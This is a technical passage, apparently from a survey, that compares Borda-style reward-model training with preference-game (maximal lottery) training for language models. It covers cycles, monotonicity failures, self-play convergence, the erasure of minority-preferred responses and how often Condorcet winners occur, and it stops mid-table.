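A top cycle of three responses always gets used in full, since the policy must mix at least three. Larger top cycles need not be. Liu and colleagues give this example with four responses:

| Share who prefer the row to the column | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | – | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| y2 | 1/3 | – | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| y3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | – | 2/3 |
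| y4 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | – |

Majorities prefer y1 to y2, y2 to y3, y3 to y4 and y4 to y1, so all four responses belong to the top cycle. But the only equilibrium policy produces y1, y2 and y3 with probability 1/3 each and never produces y4. Against this policy, each of the first three responses wins with probability ½, while y4 wins with probability (2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3) / 3 = 4/9. Any policy that sometimes produces y4 would therefore win less than half the time against the equilibrium policy.

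Three annotators are enough to produce this matrix, if one ranks the responses y4, y1, y2, y3 from best to worst, another ranks them y2, y3, y4, y1, and the third ranks them y3, y1, y2, y4. The policy produces y1 a third of the time and never produces y4, even though one annotator likes y4 best and none likes y1 best.

### A formula for cycles of three

Suppose majorities prefer y₁ to y₂, y₂ to y₃ and y₃ to y₁. Let m₁₂, m₂₃ and m₃₁ be the three margins, all positive, and let π₁, π₂ and π₃ be the probabilities of the responses in the equilibrium policy.

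Each response must have an average margin of exactly zero against the policy. If one had more, an opponent could win by always producing it. If one had less and none had more, the policy's average margin against itself would be negative, but a policy always ties with itself. For y1, which beats y2 and loses to y3, and for y2, which beats y3 and loses to y1, this gives

m₁₂π₂ = m₃₁π₃ and m₂₃π₃ = m₁₂π₁.

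It follows that

π₁ : π₂ : π₃ = m₂₃ : m₃₁ : m₁₂.

Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins in a response's own comparisons affect its probability only because the three probabilities must add up to 1.

Take twenty annotators with these rankings:

- six rank y1, y2, y3
- five rank y2, y3, y1
- six rank y3, y1, y2
- three rank y3, y2, y1

Then P(y1 ≻ y2) = 0.6, P(y2 ≻ y3) = 0.55 and P(y3 ≻ y1) = 0.7, so the margins are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. The formula gives y1, y2 and y3 probabilities in the ratio 0.1 : 0.4 : 0.2, or 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7.

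If two of the three annotators in the last group move y1 above y2, P(y1 ≻ y2) rises to 0.7 and its margin to 0.4, while the other comparisons stay the same. The new ratio is 0.1 : 0.4 : 0.4, which gives probabilities of 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9.

| Response | Annotators who rank it first | Borda score before | Probability before | Borda score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 6 of 20 | 0.450 | 14% | 0.500 | 11% |
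| y2 | 5 of 20 | 0.475 | 57% | 0.425 | 44% |
| y3 | 9 of 20 | 0.575 | 29% | 0.575 | 44% |

Before the change, y3 has the most first places and the highest Borda score, but the policy produces y2 twice as often as y3. After the change, y1 is more popular, but the policy produces it less often. The example shows that maximal lotteries violate monotonicity, which requires that moving an alternative up in some rankings never harms it.

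The equation for y2 explains the fall. In equilibrium, y2 must break even against the policy, so its losses to y1 must equal its gains from y3. If y2 starts losing to y1 more heavily, it can break even only if the policy produces y1 less often relative to y3.

The failure also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, as Borda's rule did. The two who changed their minds like y3 best. If they still thought y1 was the worst response and only pretended to prefer it to y2, they would raise the probability of y3 from 29% to 44% and lower the probability of y1 from 14% to 11%.

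Only the ratios between the margins affect the result. Majorities of 51%, 50.5% and 52% would give the same probabilities as the original 60%, 55% and 70%, so nearly even splits among annotators can produce the same policy as clear majorities.

Small changes in preferences can also have large effects when a majority is narrow. With the original figures, as P(y2 ≻ y3) falls from 0.55 towards one half, the probability of y1 shrinks towards zero, and those of y2 and y3 approach two thirds and one third. Once the share drops below one half, y3 beats both rivals and gets all the probability, so y2's probability falls from two thirds to zero. Since real preference matrices are estimated from sparse votes, a sampling error of a percentage point could decide which of these policies a developer gets.

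The equilibrium probabilities form a mixture against which an opponent has no winning reply. They do not measure support, so a probability of 14% does not mean that 14% of people want that response. The mixture can even favour a response that few people like best.

### A policy that is Borda-optimal against itself

In reward-model training, the responses that developers chose to show annotators determine the comparison distribution behind the Borda scores. In the game, the opponent's responses determine this distribution, and at equilibrium the opponent can be a copy of the policy.

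An equilibrium policy therefore produces only responses with the highest possible Borda score when the policy itself is the comparison distribution. No response can score above ½ against an equilibrium policy, and the policy's own responses average ½, so each of them must score exactly ½. Conversely, a policy that produces only responses with the highest Borda score against itself is an equilibrium policy. Its responses average ½ against itself, so the highest score is ½ and no opponent can do better.

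In the five-annotator example, B's Borda score of 0.7 comes mostly from its unanimous wins over C. Those wins don't help B against a policy that always produces B, because that policy never produces C. Against it, B scores 0.5 and A scores 0.6, so A is a better response than B. Against a policy that always produces A, A scores 0.5 and B and C each score 0.4, so A is the best response. B's higher Borda score therefore depends on comparisons with C, which the trained model would not produce.

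This makes the game's result seem more relevant to the finished model, since users see only the responses it produces. Borda's supporters could reply that the comparisons with C are still informative because they show that B is nobody's last choice.

### Training by self-play

The Borda description also suggests a way to train. A developer can reward each response by its win rate against other responses from the current policy, update the policy, and repeat. This is called self-play because the policy is its own opponent. Maura-Rivero and colleagues set out one such algorithm in detail, the self-play method that Swamy and colleagues proposed in 2024 under the name SPO. In each round:

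1. The current policy produces k responses to a prompt.
2. A preference function estimates P(yᵢ ≻ yⱼ) for each pair of them.
3. Each response gets the reward rᵢ = Σ P(yᵢ ≻ yⱼ) / (k − 1), where the sum runs over the other k − 1 responses.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm makes responses with high rewards more likely.

The reward in step 3 estimates the response's Borda score against the current policy. Standard RLHF uses a fixed reward model, but here the same response can earn a high reward in one round and a low one later.

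Suppose that training in the cycle with probabilities of 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7 starts with all three responses equally likely. The rewards then follow the ordinary Borda scores, so y3 earns the most and becomes more common. Once y3 is common, y2 earns more, because a majority prefers it to y3. As y2 spreads, y1 earns more, and as y1 spreads, y3 becomes common again. The policy can keep circling the equilibrium without converging to it.

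Heymann describes an even simpler procedure with the same logic, which Brandl and Brandt published in 2024. An urn contains many balls, each labelled with an alternative. Someone draws two balls, asks a random voter which alternative is better, relabels the losing ball with the winner's name and puts both balls back. Occasionally, a random ball gets a random new label, which keeps any alternative from disappearing permanently. Under some technical conditions, the average composition of the urn over time approaches a maximal lottery.

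If p(y) is the share of balls labelled y, one draw changes their number on average by 2p(y) times y's average margin against a ball drawn at random from the urn. So alternatives that beat the current mixture become more common, and those that lose to it become rarer. Biologists use nearly the same equation, the replicator equation, to model species whose success depends on which other species are common. Heymann adapted the urn procedure to neural networks, partly because it concentrates annotators' effort on alternatives that could still win.

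### Whether the final model reaches the equilibrium

If training circles the equilibrium, the average of all the policies can be close to it even when the final policy is not. The guarantee for SPO covers only this average. A useful guarantee has to cover the final policy, because the average is impractical for language models. As Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) point out in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, the developer would have to store and run every past version of the model.

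Munos and colleagues had already given such a guarantee for their algorithm, Nash-MD, but only for the game with the KL penalty, whose equilibrium generally differs from the maximal lottery. Zhou and colleagues extended the guarantee to the original game. Their algorithm, EGPO, takes a trial step, measures win rates against the resulting policy, then goes back and uses those win rates to take the real step. This accounts for how the opponent is about to change, which damps the circling. When the win rates are noisy, the policy still converges at the same speed in the penalised game, but only to within a distance that depends on the amount of noise. In tests with language models, EGPO's models won more comparisons than those of rival algorithms after the same number of passes through the data.

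Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, obtained much faster convergence without any penalty. They used an older algorithm, optimistic multiplicative weights update (OMWU), which also uses a prediction of the opponent's next move. After an initial period, each step shrinks the distance to the equilibrium by a roughly constant factor. The table gives the number of steps needed to get within a small distance δ of an equilibrium of the original game, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors.

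| Algorithm | Policy the guarantee covers | Steps to reach the original game's equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| SPO | Average of all policies | 1/δ² |
| Nash-MD | Final policy | No bound, as the guarantee is for the penalised game |
| EGPO | Final policy | 1/δ |
| OMWU | Final policy | log(1/δ), if some equilibrium uses every response |

The condition in the last row is very restrictive, although Chen and colleagues call it natural. It fails whenever there is a Condorcet winner among two or more responses and, if there are no ties, whenever any response lies outside the top cycle. A language model can produce nonsense that everyone would rank below every sensible answer, so the condition can hardly ever hold for the full set of responses. It could hold for a short list of good candidates, but the example with four responses violates it even though all four are in the top cycle.

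The initial period may also be long. The bound on its length contains the inverse sixth power of the smallest equilibrium probability, which can't exceed one in a thousand when there are a thousand responses. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2024 result by Cai and colleagues that the final policy can converge arbitrarily slowly under a broad class of algorithms, including OMWU, even in games with only two options.

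These guarantees mostly assume that a developer can set the probability of each response separately. This isn't possible with a neural network, because changing its parameters affects many responses at once. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses simple self-play for parameterized policies and proves that the final policy converges with high probability. It also identifies a possible source of instability and therefore adds a proximal point step, which solves a series of easier games that each keep the policy close to its previous version. The paper uses a practical version of this method, Nash Prox, to train language models.

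Most of the analyses also take the preference matrix as given. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) assumes the developer has to learn it during training, and proposes an algorithm that explores with an adversarial policy to find comparisons the current model would not generate by itself. Errors in the estimated matrix matter in practice because a convergence guarantee applies to the equilibrium of the matrix the developer uses. If that matrix puts a narrow majority on the wrong side of one half, an algorithm that converges will still reach the wrong policy.

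## When a majority removes minority-preferred responses

Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, reward-model training gives all the probability to the response with the highest Borda score. Preference-game training gives it all to the Condorcet winner, or spreads it over several responses if there isn't one. A method erases a response when its target gives that response zero probability. Both methods erase most responses, which is usually what developers want, since most possible responses are bad. Erasure matters more when a sizeable minority of annotators, or even a majority, like the erased response best.

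### Two responses

With only two responses, both methods always produce the more popular one, however narrow its lead. If annotators split 51 to 49 and two in every hundred switch to the minority response, the output reverses completely. Kim and colleagues object that the output is this sensitive and that it does not represent the annotators.

The reversal can also come from sampling. If a developer asks 100 people from a population split 51 to 49, there is about a 38% chance that most of them prefer the less popular response. The trained model would then never produce the more popular one. The chance is still about 26% with 1,001 people and falls to 2% with around 10,000.

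Such a mistake does less harm than the change in output suggests, because when opinion is this close, choosing the wrong response disappoints only two more people in every hundred than choosing the right one. The larger harm is that about half the population loses its preferred response whichever one is chosen, and collecting more data does not help them. They lose very little if the two responses are wordings of the same recipe, but if the responses are opposing answers to a moral question, they never see their own view.

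### An outright majority

With three or more responses, the two methods can remove different people's favourites. If more than half of annotators rank A first, whether 51% or 99%, the game always produces A and removes every other response. Reward-model training can instead remove A, as in the five-annotator example, where 60% rank A first but B has the higher Borda score.

One can calculate how large the majority must be for A to be safe. Let q be the share of annotators who rank A first among m responses, and suppose that annotators compare every pair equally often. A does worst when everyone else ranks it last, which gives it a Borda score of exactly q. Its most dangerous rival is a response B that A's supporters all rank second and everyone else ranks first. A's supporters prefer B to m − 2 of B's m − 1 rivals, so B's Borda score is

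q(m − 2)/(m − 1) + (1 − q).

A's score is higher only if

q > (m − 1)/m.

The threshold is one half for two responses, two thirds for three, 90% for ten and 99% for a hundred. Kondratev and Nesterov (2018), in *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules*, derive it as part of a more general result and note that Baharad and Nitzan had calculated it in 2002.

Suppose 85% of annotators rank A first and B second among ten responses, and the other 15% rank B first and A last. A's Borda score is 0.85 and B's is 0.85 × 8/9 + 0.15, or about 0.91. Reward-model training would always produce B, even though 85% of annotators prefer A to every other response.

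Preferences this unfavourable to A are probably rare, because they require all of A's supporters to agree on their second choice. If the supporters instead spread the other nine responses evenly over the places below A, a 65% majority is enough for A to win, even if everyone else ranks A last. But the guarantee weakens as developers compare more responses, and for open-ended text it covers little more than cases where everyone agrees.

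In open-ended text, a majority is also unlikely to agree on one exact response, and more likely to share a view that many responses express. Suppose that more than half of annotators rank every response in some set above every response outside it, but disagree about the order within the set. Each response in the set then beats each one outside, so the top cycle lies within the set, and the game's equilibrium gives zero probability to every response outside that cycle. A majority can therefore remove all other kinds of answer even if it agrees only on the kind it wants.

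Borda's rule gives such a majority a weaker guarantee. If the set contains k of the m responses, Kondratev and Nesterov show that the winner is sure to come from it only when the majority's share is above (2m − k − 1)/(2m). They give an example with 100 voters and four candidates:

- 29 rank a, b, c, d
- 28 rank b, a, c, d
- 22 rank c, d, a, b
- 21 rank c, d, b, a

Here 57 of the 100 voters prefer both a and b to both c and d, which is short of the 62.5% threshold. The Borda scores are 0.55 for a, 0.54 for b, 0.62 for c and 0.29 for d, so reward-model training would select c and remove both candidates that the majority preferred. The game would select a, which beats b by 51 to 49 and each of the others by 57 to 43. This would remove c, the candidate with the most first places.

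Borda's rule is one of three that Kondratev and Nesterov recommend for protecting minorities. Under it, even a large majority can't always make its favourite win, but any majority can block a candidate that it ranks last. That protection means less for a language model trained without a penalty, because the winning response gets all the probability. Minorities have a better chance of winning outright under Borda's rule, but they get no share of the output when they lose. In the example with ten responses, protecting the minority means that the other 85% of annotators lose their first choice.

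### Compromise responses

When no response has an outright majority, both methods may agree on one that few people rank first. Suppose that:

- 40% of annotators rank X, Z, Y
- 35% rank Y, Z, X
- 25% rank Z, X, Y

Z beats X with 60% of the votes and Y with 65%, so it is the Condorcet winner and the game always produces it. Z also has the highest Borda score, with (0.60 + 0.65)/2 = 0.625, compared with 0.525 for X and 0.35 for Y. Both methods therefore remove X and Y, and three quarters of the annotators lose their favourite, including the largest group, whose first choice is X.

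Z could win with far fewer first places. If 49.5% of annotators rank X, Z, Y, another 49.5% rank Y, Z, X, and only 1% rank Z, X, Y, then Z beats each rival with 50.5% of the votes and has the highest Borda score. Z gets all the probability because the other 99% rank it second. Both methods switch to X only when more than half of annotators rank X first.

This may well be a good result. Nobody ranks Z last, whereas a model that always produced X would give 35% of the annotators in the original example their last choice. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's rule as favouring broad acceptability over strong support. They also report the classic objection that the rule favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. The objection applies equally to the game in this example. Rankings can't settle whether the result is good, because they don't record whether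 X's supporters find Z nearly as good or barely tolerable.

A compromise response can also remove the others without further training. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) draw candidate responses from an existing model and compute the game's equilibrium among them. If one candidate beats each of the others, this method always returns it, even if few people rank it first.

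### Cycles

If no response beats all the others and there are no exact ties, the game gives at least three responses some probability. Reward-model training still produces only the response with the highest Borda score. If several responses share the highest score, every mixture of them earns the same expected reward, so which of them the model produces depends on chance in sampling and training.

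A lottery that mixes several responses still depends on who the annotators are. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) applies the same rule to language models instead of responses. Its example combines two groups of comparisons. In the English group, one model beats all the others and gets all the probability, while in the other group the probability is split among several models. Slightly changing the proportions in which the two groups are pooled can change the lottery considerably, even if the majority preference between each pair of models stays the same.

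A majority cycle also doesn't help responses outside it. For example, a prompt about mourning might have three secular responses, s1, s2 and s3, and one religious response, r. Nine of fifteen annotators want secular advice. Three of them rank s1, s2, s3, r, three rank s2, s3, s1, r, and three rank s3, s1, s2, r. The other six rank r first, then put the secular responses in the same three orders, with two annotators for each order.

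Each secular response then beats one of the other two ten to five and loses to the other by the same margin. All three beat r nine to six. The game produces each secular response a third of the time and never produces r, even though 40% of annotators rank r first, twice as many as rank any one secular response first.

The table compares the examples by how many annotators lose their first choice. It includes the earlier cycle of twenty annotators, in which the game's probabilities were 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7.

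| Example | Share who rank each response first | Reward-model training produces | Share who lose their first choice | Preference-game training produces | Share who lose their first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two responses | 51%, 49% | The more popular one | 49% | The more popular one | 49% |
| Outright majority, three responses | A 60%, B 40%, C 0% | B | 60% | A | 40% |
| Outright majority, ten responses | A 85%, B 15%, others 0% | B | 85% | A | 15% |
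| Majority split between a and b | a 29%, b 28%, c 43%, d 0% | c | 57% | a | 71% |
| Compromise | X 40%, Y 35%, Z 25% | Z | 75% | Z | 75% |
| Cycle with equal margins | A third each | One of the three, by chance | 67% | Each a third of the time | 0% |
| Cycle with unequal margins | y1 30%, y2 25%, y3 45% | y3 | 55% | y1 14%, y2 57%, y3 29% | 0% |
| Cycle among the majority's responses | r 40%, s1, s2 and s3 20% each | One secular response, by chance | 80% | Each secular response a third of the time | 40% |

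Neither method always preserves more first choices than the other. When more than half of the annotators rank the same response first, the game produces that response, so it never preserves fewer first choices than the other method. It can preserve fewer when a majority divides its first places between similar responses, as with a and b.

### The favourite-colour experiment

The favourite-colour experiment by Maura-Rivero and colleagues covers three of these cases. The researchers started with three copies of the pretrained Gemma 2 2B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. They trained one as the reward model and another to maximise that model's scores with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The third was trained through self-play with SPO, which used PPO for its updates. They set the KL penalty to zero for both policies, so the results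 are direct evidence about the methods' objectives.

The prompt ended just before the colour word, so the model's next word was its answer. Each dataset contained 2,048 comparisons. For each comparison, the researchers randomly drew two of the available colours and one annotator from the population, then recorded which colour that annotator preferred.

In the populations where 60% rank blue first, adding green, which nobody ranks first, changed the reward-trained model's answer from blue to red. The self-play model answered blue with or without green. The paper accurately presents this as support for the majority, but it also means the model almost never gave the 40% who prefer red their first choice.

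In the cycle, the reward-trained model's choice of green depended partly on chance. The paper's sample code gives the three rankings shares of 33%, 33% and 34%. If the experiment used those shares, the true Borda scores were 0.505 for blue, 0.500 for red and 0.495 for green, and the model chose the colour with the lowest score. These differences are well within the sampling error of 2,048 comparisons, so another dataset could easily have led to another colour.

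The experiment shows that a real language model can end up close to the theoretical targets even though its parameters affect all its answers at once, so the difference between the voting rules can appear in practice. But the self-play model's even split in the cycle is weaker evidence than the other results. The researchers added an even sample of colours to each batch and increased a bonus for varied output, and both steps push a model towards thirds. The algorithm as published also returns an average of all the policies from training, which can be even when no single policy is. A cycle with unequal margins would have been a better test, because a model could not reach 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7 just by spreading its answers evenly.

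A one-word task also leaves out most of what makes real preference training difficult, such as estimating preferences between responses nobody has compared, when thousands of responses may express the same view. The two runs differed in length and batch size too. Self-play ran for 30 passes with batches of 128, while the reward-trained policy ran for 4 passes with batches of 16.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite two earlier studies as evidence from real text. Both trained models to write summaries and used another language model to judge which summaries were better. The game-based methods won more comparisons than standard RLHF. Such win rates can't show whether minorities lose their preferred responses, because in the 51/49 case a model that always gives the majority's answer has the highest win rate.

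### Whether preference games preserve minority preferences

Several papers claim that the preference game respects diversity or preserves minority preferences. Munos and colleagues first argued this with an example of three groups of people. One group prefers y2 to y1, another y1 to y3, and the third y3 to y2. Each group is indifferent about the other two pairs, so each has a different favourite. If the groups are equally large, majorities form a cycle and the game produces each response a third of the time.

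Reward-model training switches entirely to y1 if the group whose favourite is y2 becomes slightly smaller, and entirely to y2 if that group becomes slightly larger. The game's probabilities change only slightly in either case. Munos and colleagues rightly count this as an advantage, since it avoids the jump that both methods make when there are two responses.

But the probabilities move in the wrong direction. Let the group that favours y2 shrink to 10%, while each of the others grows to 45%. The paper's formula then gives these results:

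| Response | Share of people whose favourite it is | Probability in the game |
|---|---|---|
| y1 | 45% | 45% |
| y2 | 10% | 45% |
| y3 | 45% | 10% |

The response that 10% of people favour appears 45% of the time, and a response that 45% favour appears 10% of the time. This happens because, in a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The probability of y3 depends on the margin between y1 and y2, and only the smallest group has a preference between those. This is not visible in the original example because all three groups are the same size.

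*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) also argues from a symmetric cycle that if each of three raters has a different favourite, a policy that respects their diversity should treat the alternatives equally. The equilibrium does this, but so would many other rules. Picking a random rater's favourite gives each alternative a probability of one third, and so does ignoring the raters and picking an alternative at random. A symmetric example therefore can't show that the game responds to minority support.

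Liu and colleagues use the strongest wording, describing their results as showing that minority preferences can be preserved without a penalty. They prove that the game mixes responses whenever there is no Condorcet winner, and they treat producing more than one response as equivalent to preserving minority preferences. They reasonably argue that a single response is bound to leave somebody out. But producing several responses doesn't guarantee that minority preferences are preserved, because they can all leave out the same people, as they do in the mourning example and can do in the paper's own four-response cycle.

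Liu and colleagues acknowledge that both methods collapse to a single response when there is a Condorcet winner. They argue that the game's response is better because a majority prefers it to each rival. This is a good argument for majority rule, but the responses that only a minority prefers are still removed.

When there are no ties, a minority's favourite gets positive probability in the game only if no response beats all the others and the favourite belongs to the top cycle. These conditions are sufficient in a top cycle of three, but in a larger one the favourite may still get probability zero. The conditions do not include the number of people who rank it first. A response that 49% of annotators rank first gets probability zero if the other 51% all rank it last, however much they disagree about everything else.

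The game therefore preserves responses when majorities don't decide between them. This is still useful, because reward-model training would choose arbitrarily among the responses in a symmetric cycle. But users who see several responses should not take them as a sample of what people want.

Kim and colleagues measured the effect on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from the MovieLens dataset. In each of 50 runs, they drew 100,000 pairwise comparisons to train on. For each film, they divided the probability that the policy recommended it by the share of people who ranked it first, and recorded the lowest ratio. It was zero for both reward-model training and the game, so both gave no probability to at least one film that someone had ranked first. The lowest ratio does not measure how many people lost their favourite, because a single such film makes it zero.

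The reward-trained policy had a win rate of 77.8% against a film chosen at random, the usual measure, and the game's policy had 77.1%. The small difference is expected, since a Borda score with equally likely rivals equals this win rate.

The same researchers used DPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, another small language model, on simulated preferences among ten colours. The lowest ratio was again zero to four decimal places. On a broader set of prompts, with GPT-4.1 supplying the comparisons, DPO's lowest ratios were 0.13 for responses that differed in expertise and 0.38 for those that differed in style, so every group kept some of its preferred responses. These figures rely on GPT-4.1's classification of the output, and because DPO includes a KL penalty, they don't measure what the method would do without one.

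Changing the game's payoff doesn't remove the problem. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) considers games that transform the preference shares before using them as payoffs. Many transformations still select the Condorcet winner and stay within the top cycle, but the paper proves that no smooth transformation can make the policy match the annotators' preferences exactly. If annotators split 51% to 49% between two responses, an exact match would mean producing them 51% and 49% of the time.

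Kim and colleagues prove more generally that no rule can always give a Condorcet winner all the probability and also guarantee every first choice some fraction of its support. In the compromise example, giving Z all the probability leaves none for X and Y, which are the first choices of 75% of annotators. A developer who wants to keep X or Y has to let the model sometimes produce a response that most annotators like less than Z.

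## How often no response beats all the others

Apart from exact ties, the preference game produces more than one response only when there is no Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues argue that there usually isn't one. They prove that a Condorcet winner almost never exists if annotators' rankings follow a certain random model and the list of responses is long enough. But the theorem describes a few annotators ranking a long list of unrelated responses, which is unlike most preference data.

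### Rankings drawn at random

In the Luce model, m annotators each independently rank n responses. Every response has a positive weight, which is the same for all annotators. An annotator picks a first choice at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, then picks a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If the weights are 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, an annotator ranks them A, B, C with probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3. If all the weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely, which voting theorists call impartial culture.

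Liu and colleagues allow unequal weights, as long as they stay between two fixed positive limits however long the list becomes. For any fixed number of annotators m ≥ 3, they prove two results:

- The chance that majorities form at least one cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n) for some positive constants c₁ and c₂, so it approaches one exponentially as n grows.
- The chance of a Condorcet winner shrinks like n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), ignoring logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up.

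With three annotators, the exponent is 1 − 3/2 = −1/2, so for long lists, multiplying the length by 100 makes a Condorcet winner about a tenth as likely. With five annotators, the exponent is −2/3, and it approaches −1 as odd panels grow. For even panels of four or more, it is exactly −1, because a single tie stops a response from being a Condorcet winner.

These are rates of decline, and the probabilities themselves can stay high until the list of responses is long. With three annotators and equal weights, the chance of a Condorcet winner among n responses is close to 2.78/√n − 2/n, which is about 68% for ten responses, 26% for 100 and 9% for 1,000. With larger panels and unequal weights, the theorem's upper bound is very loose. It contains the factor (2R)^(2m), where m is the number of annotators and R is the ratio of the largest allowed weight to the smallest. For 11 annotators and a ratio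 of two, this factor is about 18 trillion, so the bound gives no information unless the list is extremely long.

### Why long lists rarely have a winner

The proof models each annotator's ranking as a race in which every response finishes at an independent random time, and responses with larger weights tend to finish sooner. If the times are exponentially distributed with the weights as their rates, the finishing order has exactly the Luce distribution.

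Suppose three annotators rank 100 responses of equal weight. A response is the Condorcet winner only if no rival is ahead of it on two of the three lists. If it is about tenth on every list, a given rival is ahead of it on two particular lists with a probability of about 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100, so at least one of the 99 rivals probably is. A response therefore has to be in roughly the top ten on all three lists to have a good chance of winning. The probability of this is about 1/1,000 for each response, or about 1/10 for all 100 together. This is lower than the true figure of 26% because it ignores constants, but the estimate falls at the correct rate as the number of responses grows. With n responses, a winner has to be in roughly the top √n on all three lists. The probability of this is about n^(−3/2) for each response, so the probability that there is a winner is about n^(−1/2).

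Cycles become almost certain as the list of responses grows, which can be seen by splitting the list into separate groups of three. If three annotators are each equally likely to give any ranking, each group has a 1/18 chance of containing a cycle, independently of the other groups. A list of 100 responses contains 33 such groups, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)³³, or about 85%. With 300 responses, it is at least about 99.7%.

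A cycle doesn't rule out a Condorcet winner, as an earlier example showed. With 100 responses, the figures of 85% and 26% add up to 111%, so a cycle and a Condorcet winner must occur together at least 11% of the time. The two results concern different methods. Liu and colleagues show that, without ties, some set of scores can reproduce every majority preference if and only if there is no cycle. The result on cycles is therefore about the limits of reward models, and only the result on Condorcet winners is about whether the game mixes responses.

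### Small panels and large populations

In the Luce model, the probability that an annotator prefers y to z is λ(y) / (λ(y) + λ(z)), where λ(y) is the weight of y. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the logarithm of the weight as the score. A large population that follows the model therefore has no majority cycles, and its Condorcet winner is the response with the highest weight, unless several share that weight. As the number of annotators grows with n fixed, the recorded shares approach these probabilities, and the chance of finding the Condorcet winner approaches one.

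The theorem reaches the opposite conclusion because it fixes the number of annotators and lets the number of responses grow. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* confuses the two when it says cycles become almost certain "as the annotator pool grows".

Suppose one response has a weight of 1.5 and 99 others have a weight of 1. In the population, 60% prefer the first response to any given rival. But if a developer asks only three annotators, the first response has a less than 1% chance of being their Condorcet winner. About a quarter of three-person panels have some other winner, and most of the rest have none. With 501 annotators, the first response is the Condorcet winner at least 99.5% of the time.

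The last figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error. If a share of at least ½ + δ of the population prefers the favourite to each rival, the chance that m annotators fail to identify it as the Condorcet winner is at most

(n − 1) e^(−2mδ²).

The number of annotators therefore needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of responses. With a 60% majority against each of 999 rivals, 500 annotators are enough to keep the chance of failure below 5%. Liu and colleagues leave open what happens when the numbers of annotators and responses both grow. This bound settles the case where the favourite's lead doesn't shrink.

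Voting researchers have seen the same effect in simulations. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) describes drawing voters from a normal distribution of opinion, which has no cycles when the population is infinite. Cycles appear more often when the simulation draws fewer voters. In similar simulations with ten candidates, *Minimax is the best electoral system after all* (2016) found that cycles virtually disappear with 10,000 voters.

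In the theorem's setting, when the game mixes responses, the mixture reflects which few people the developer happened to ask. It doesn't preserve a minority view, because another panel from the same population would give a different mixture. In practice, a preference model pools votes from many annotators across many prompts, so its estimates are probably closer to the large population than to a panel of three. The theorem is more relevant to a developer who takes majority verdicts from a few annotators on a long list.

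Equal weights are an exception. Every pair then splits evenly in the population, so sampling chance alone determines each recorded majority, however many annotators there are. With three responses, the probability of having no Condorcet winner is 5.6% for three annotators and rises to 8.8% for very large odd panels. The majorities become extremely narrow, but the game's solution is still mixed when there is no Condorcet winner, because its probabilities depend only on the ratios between margins.

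### Correlated opinions and similar responses

The limits on the weights matter because they rule out near-unanimous preferences. If the largest weight is ten times the smallest, at least one annotator in eleven must prefer the worst response to the best. That is plausible for a list of competent answers but not for everything a language model could write, most of which is nonsense. Adding nonsense responses makes the list longer without adding serious competitors to the best response.

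Liu and colleagues also allow a minority of annotators to have any rankings, even coordinated ones. Their result still holds if the number of annotators who follow the Luce model exceeds half the panel size, rounded up. In a panel of five, one annotator can depart from the model, which changes the exponent from −2/3 to −1/3. The others must still draw their rankings independently, and each one's opinion of a response is still assumed to be unrelated to their opinion of a similar one.

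Real preferences usually have more structure. Suppose the responses differ only in length, and each annotator has an ideal length and likes a response less the further it is from that ideal. If the number of annotators is odd and none of them is indifferent between two responses, the favourite of the annotator with the median ideal is the Condorcet winner. This holds however many responses there are, whereas the Luce model with equal weights gives a 9% chance of a Condorcet winner for three annotators and a thousand responses. The guarantee fails when responses differ in several ways that people value differently, such as length, tone and caution. But *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* cites a 1967 result by Plott that rules out cycles even then if opinion is spread symmetrically around a centre, because the response nearer the centre wins each comparison.

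Near-identical responses also make the length of the list misleading. A thousand responses might be 200 wordings of each of five answers. An annotator who likes one wording will probably like the others, so the number of distinct answers matters more than the number of responses. With five answers and three annotators, the Luce model with equal weights gives an 84% chance that one answer beats all the others.

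The wordings of the best answer may still have no Condorcet winner, because annotators are nearly indifferent between them and small chance differences can produce a cycle. The game's solution would then be a mix of several wordings of the same answer. This counts as a mixed policy in the theorem, but it doesn't help people who wanted a different answer.

The number of cycles a researcher finds depends on how finely they distinguish responses. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* gives an example of a cycle among three responses, with a two-thirds majority in each comparison. If a reward model represents y1 and y3 identically, they count as one response, which ties with y2, and the cycle disappears. In tests on joke ratings and sushi rankings, more detailed representations captured more of people's preferences but increased the part of the error that comes from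 forcing those preferences onto a single scale.

### Cycles in elections and polls

Liu and colleagues estimate by simulation that about 6% of possible populations have a majority cycle among three responses. They randomly draw the share of the population that holds each of the six rankings, treating every combination of shares as equally likely. The exact probability under this assumption is 1/16. This would be the frequency of cycles in practice only if real populations were spread evenly over those combinations.

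Data from elections in which voters rank the candidates show how often no candidate beats all the others. *BallotRank* (2026) analysed three large collections, and *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) analysed another, which may overlap with them.

| Source | Data | Number | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
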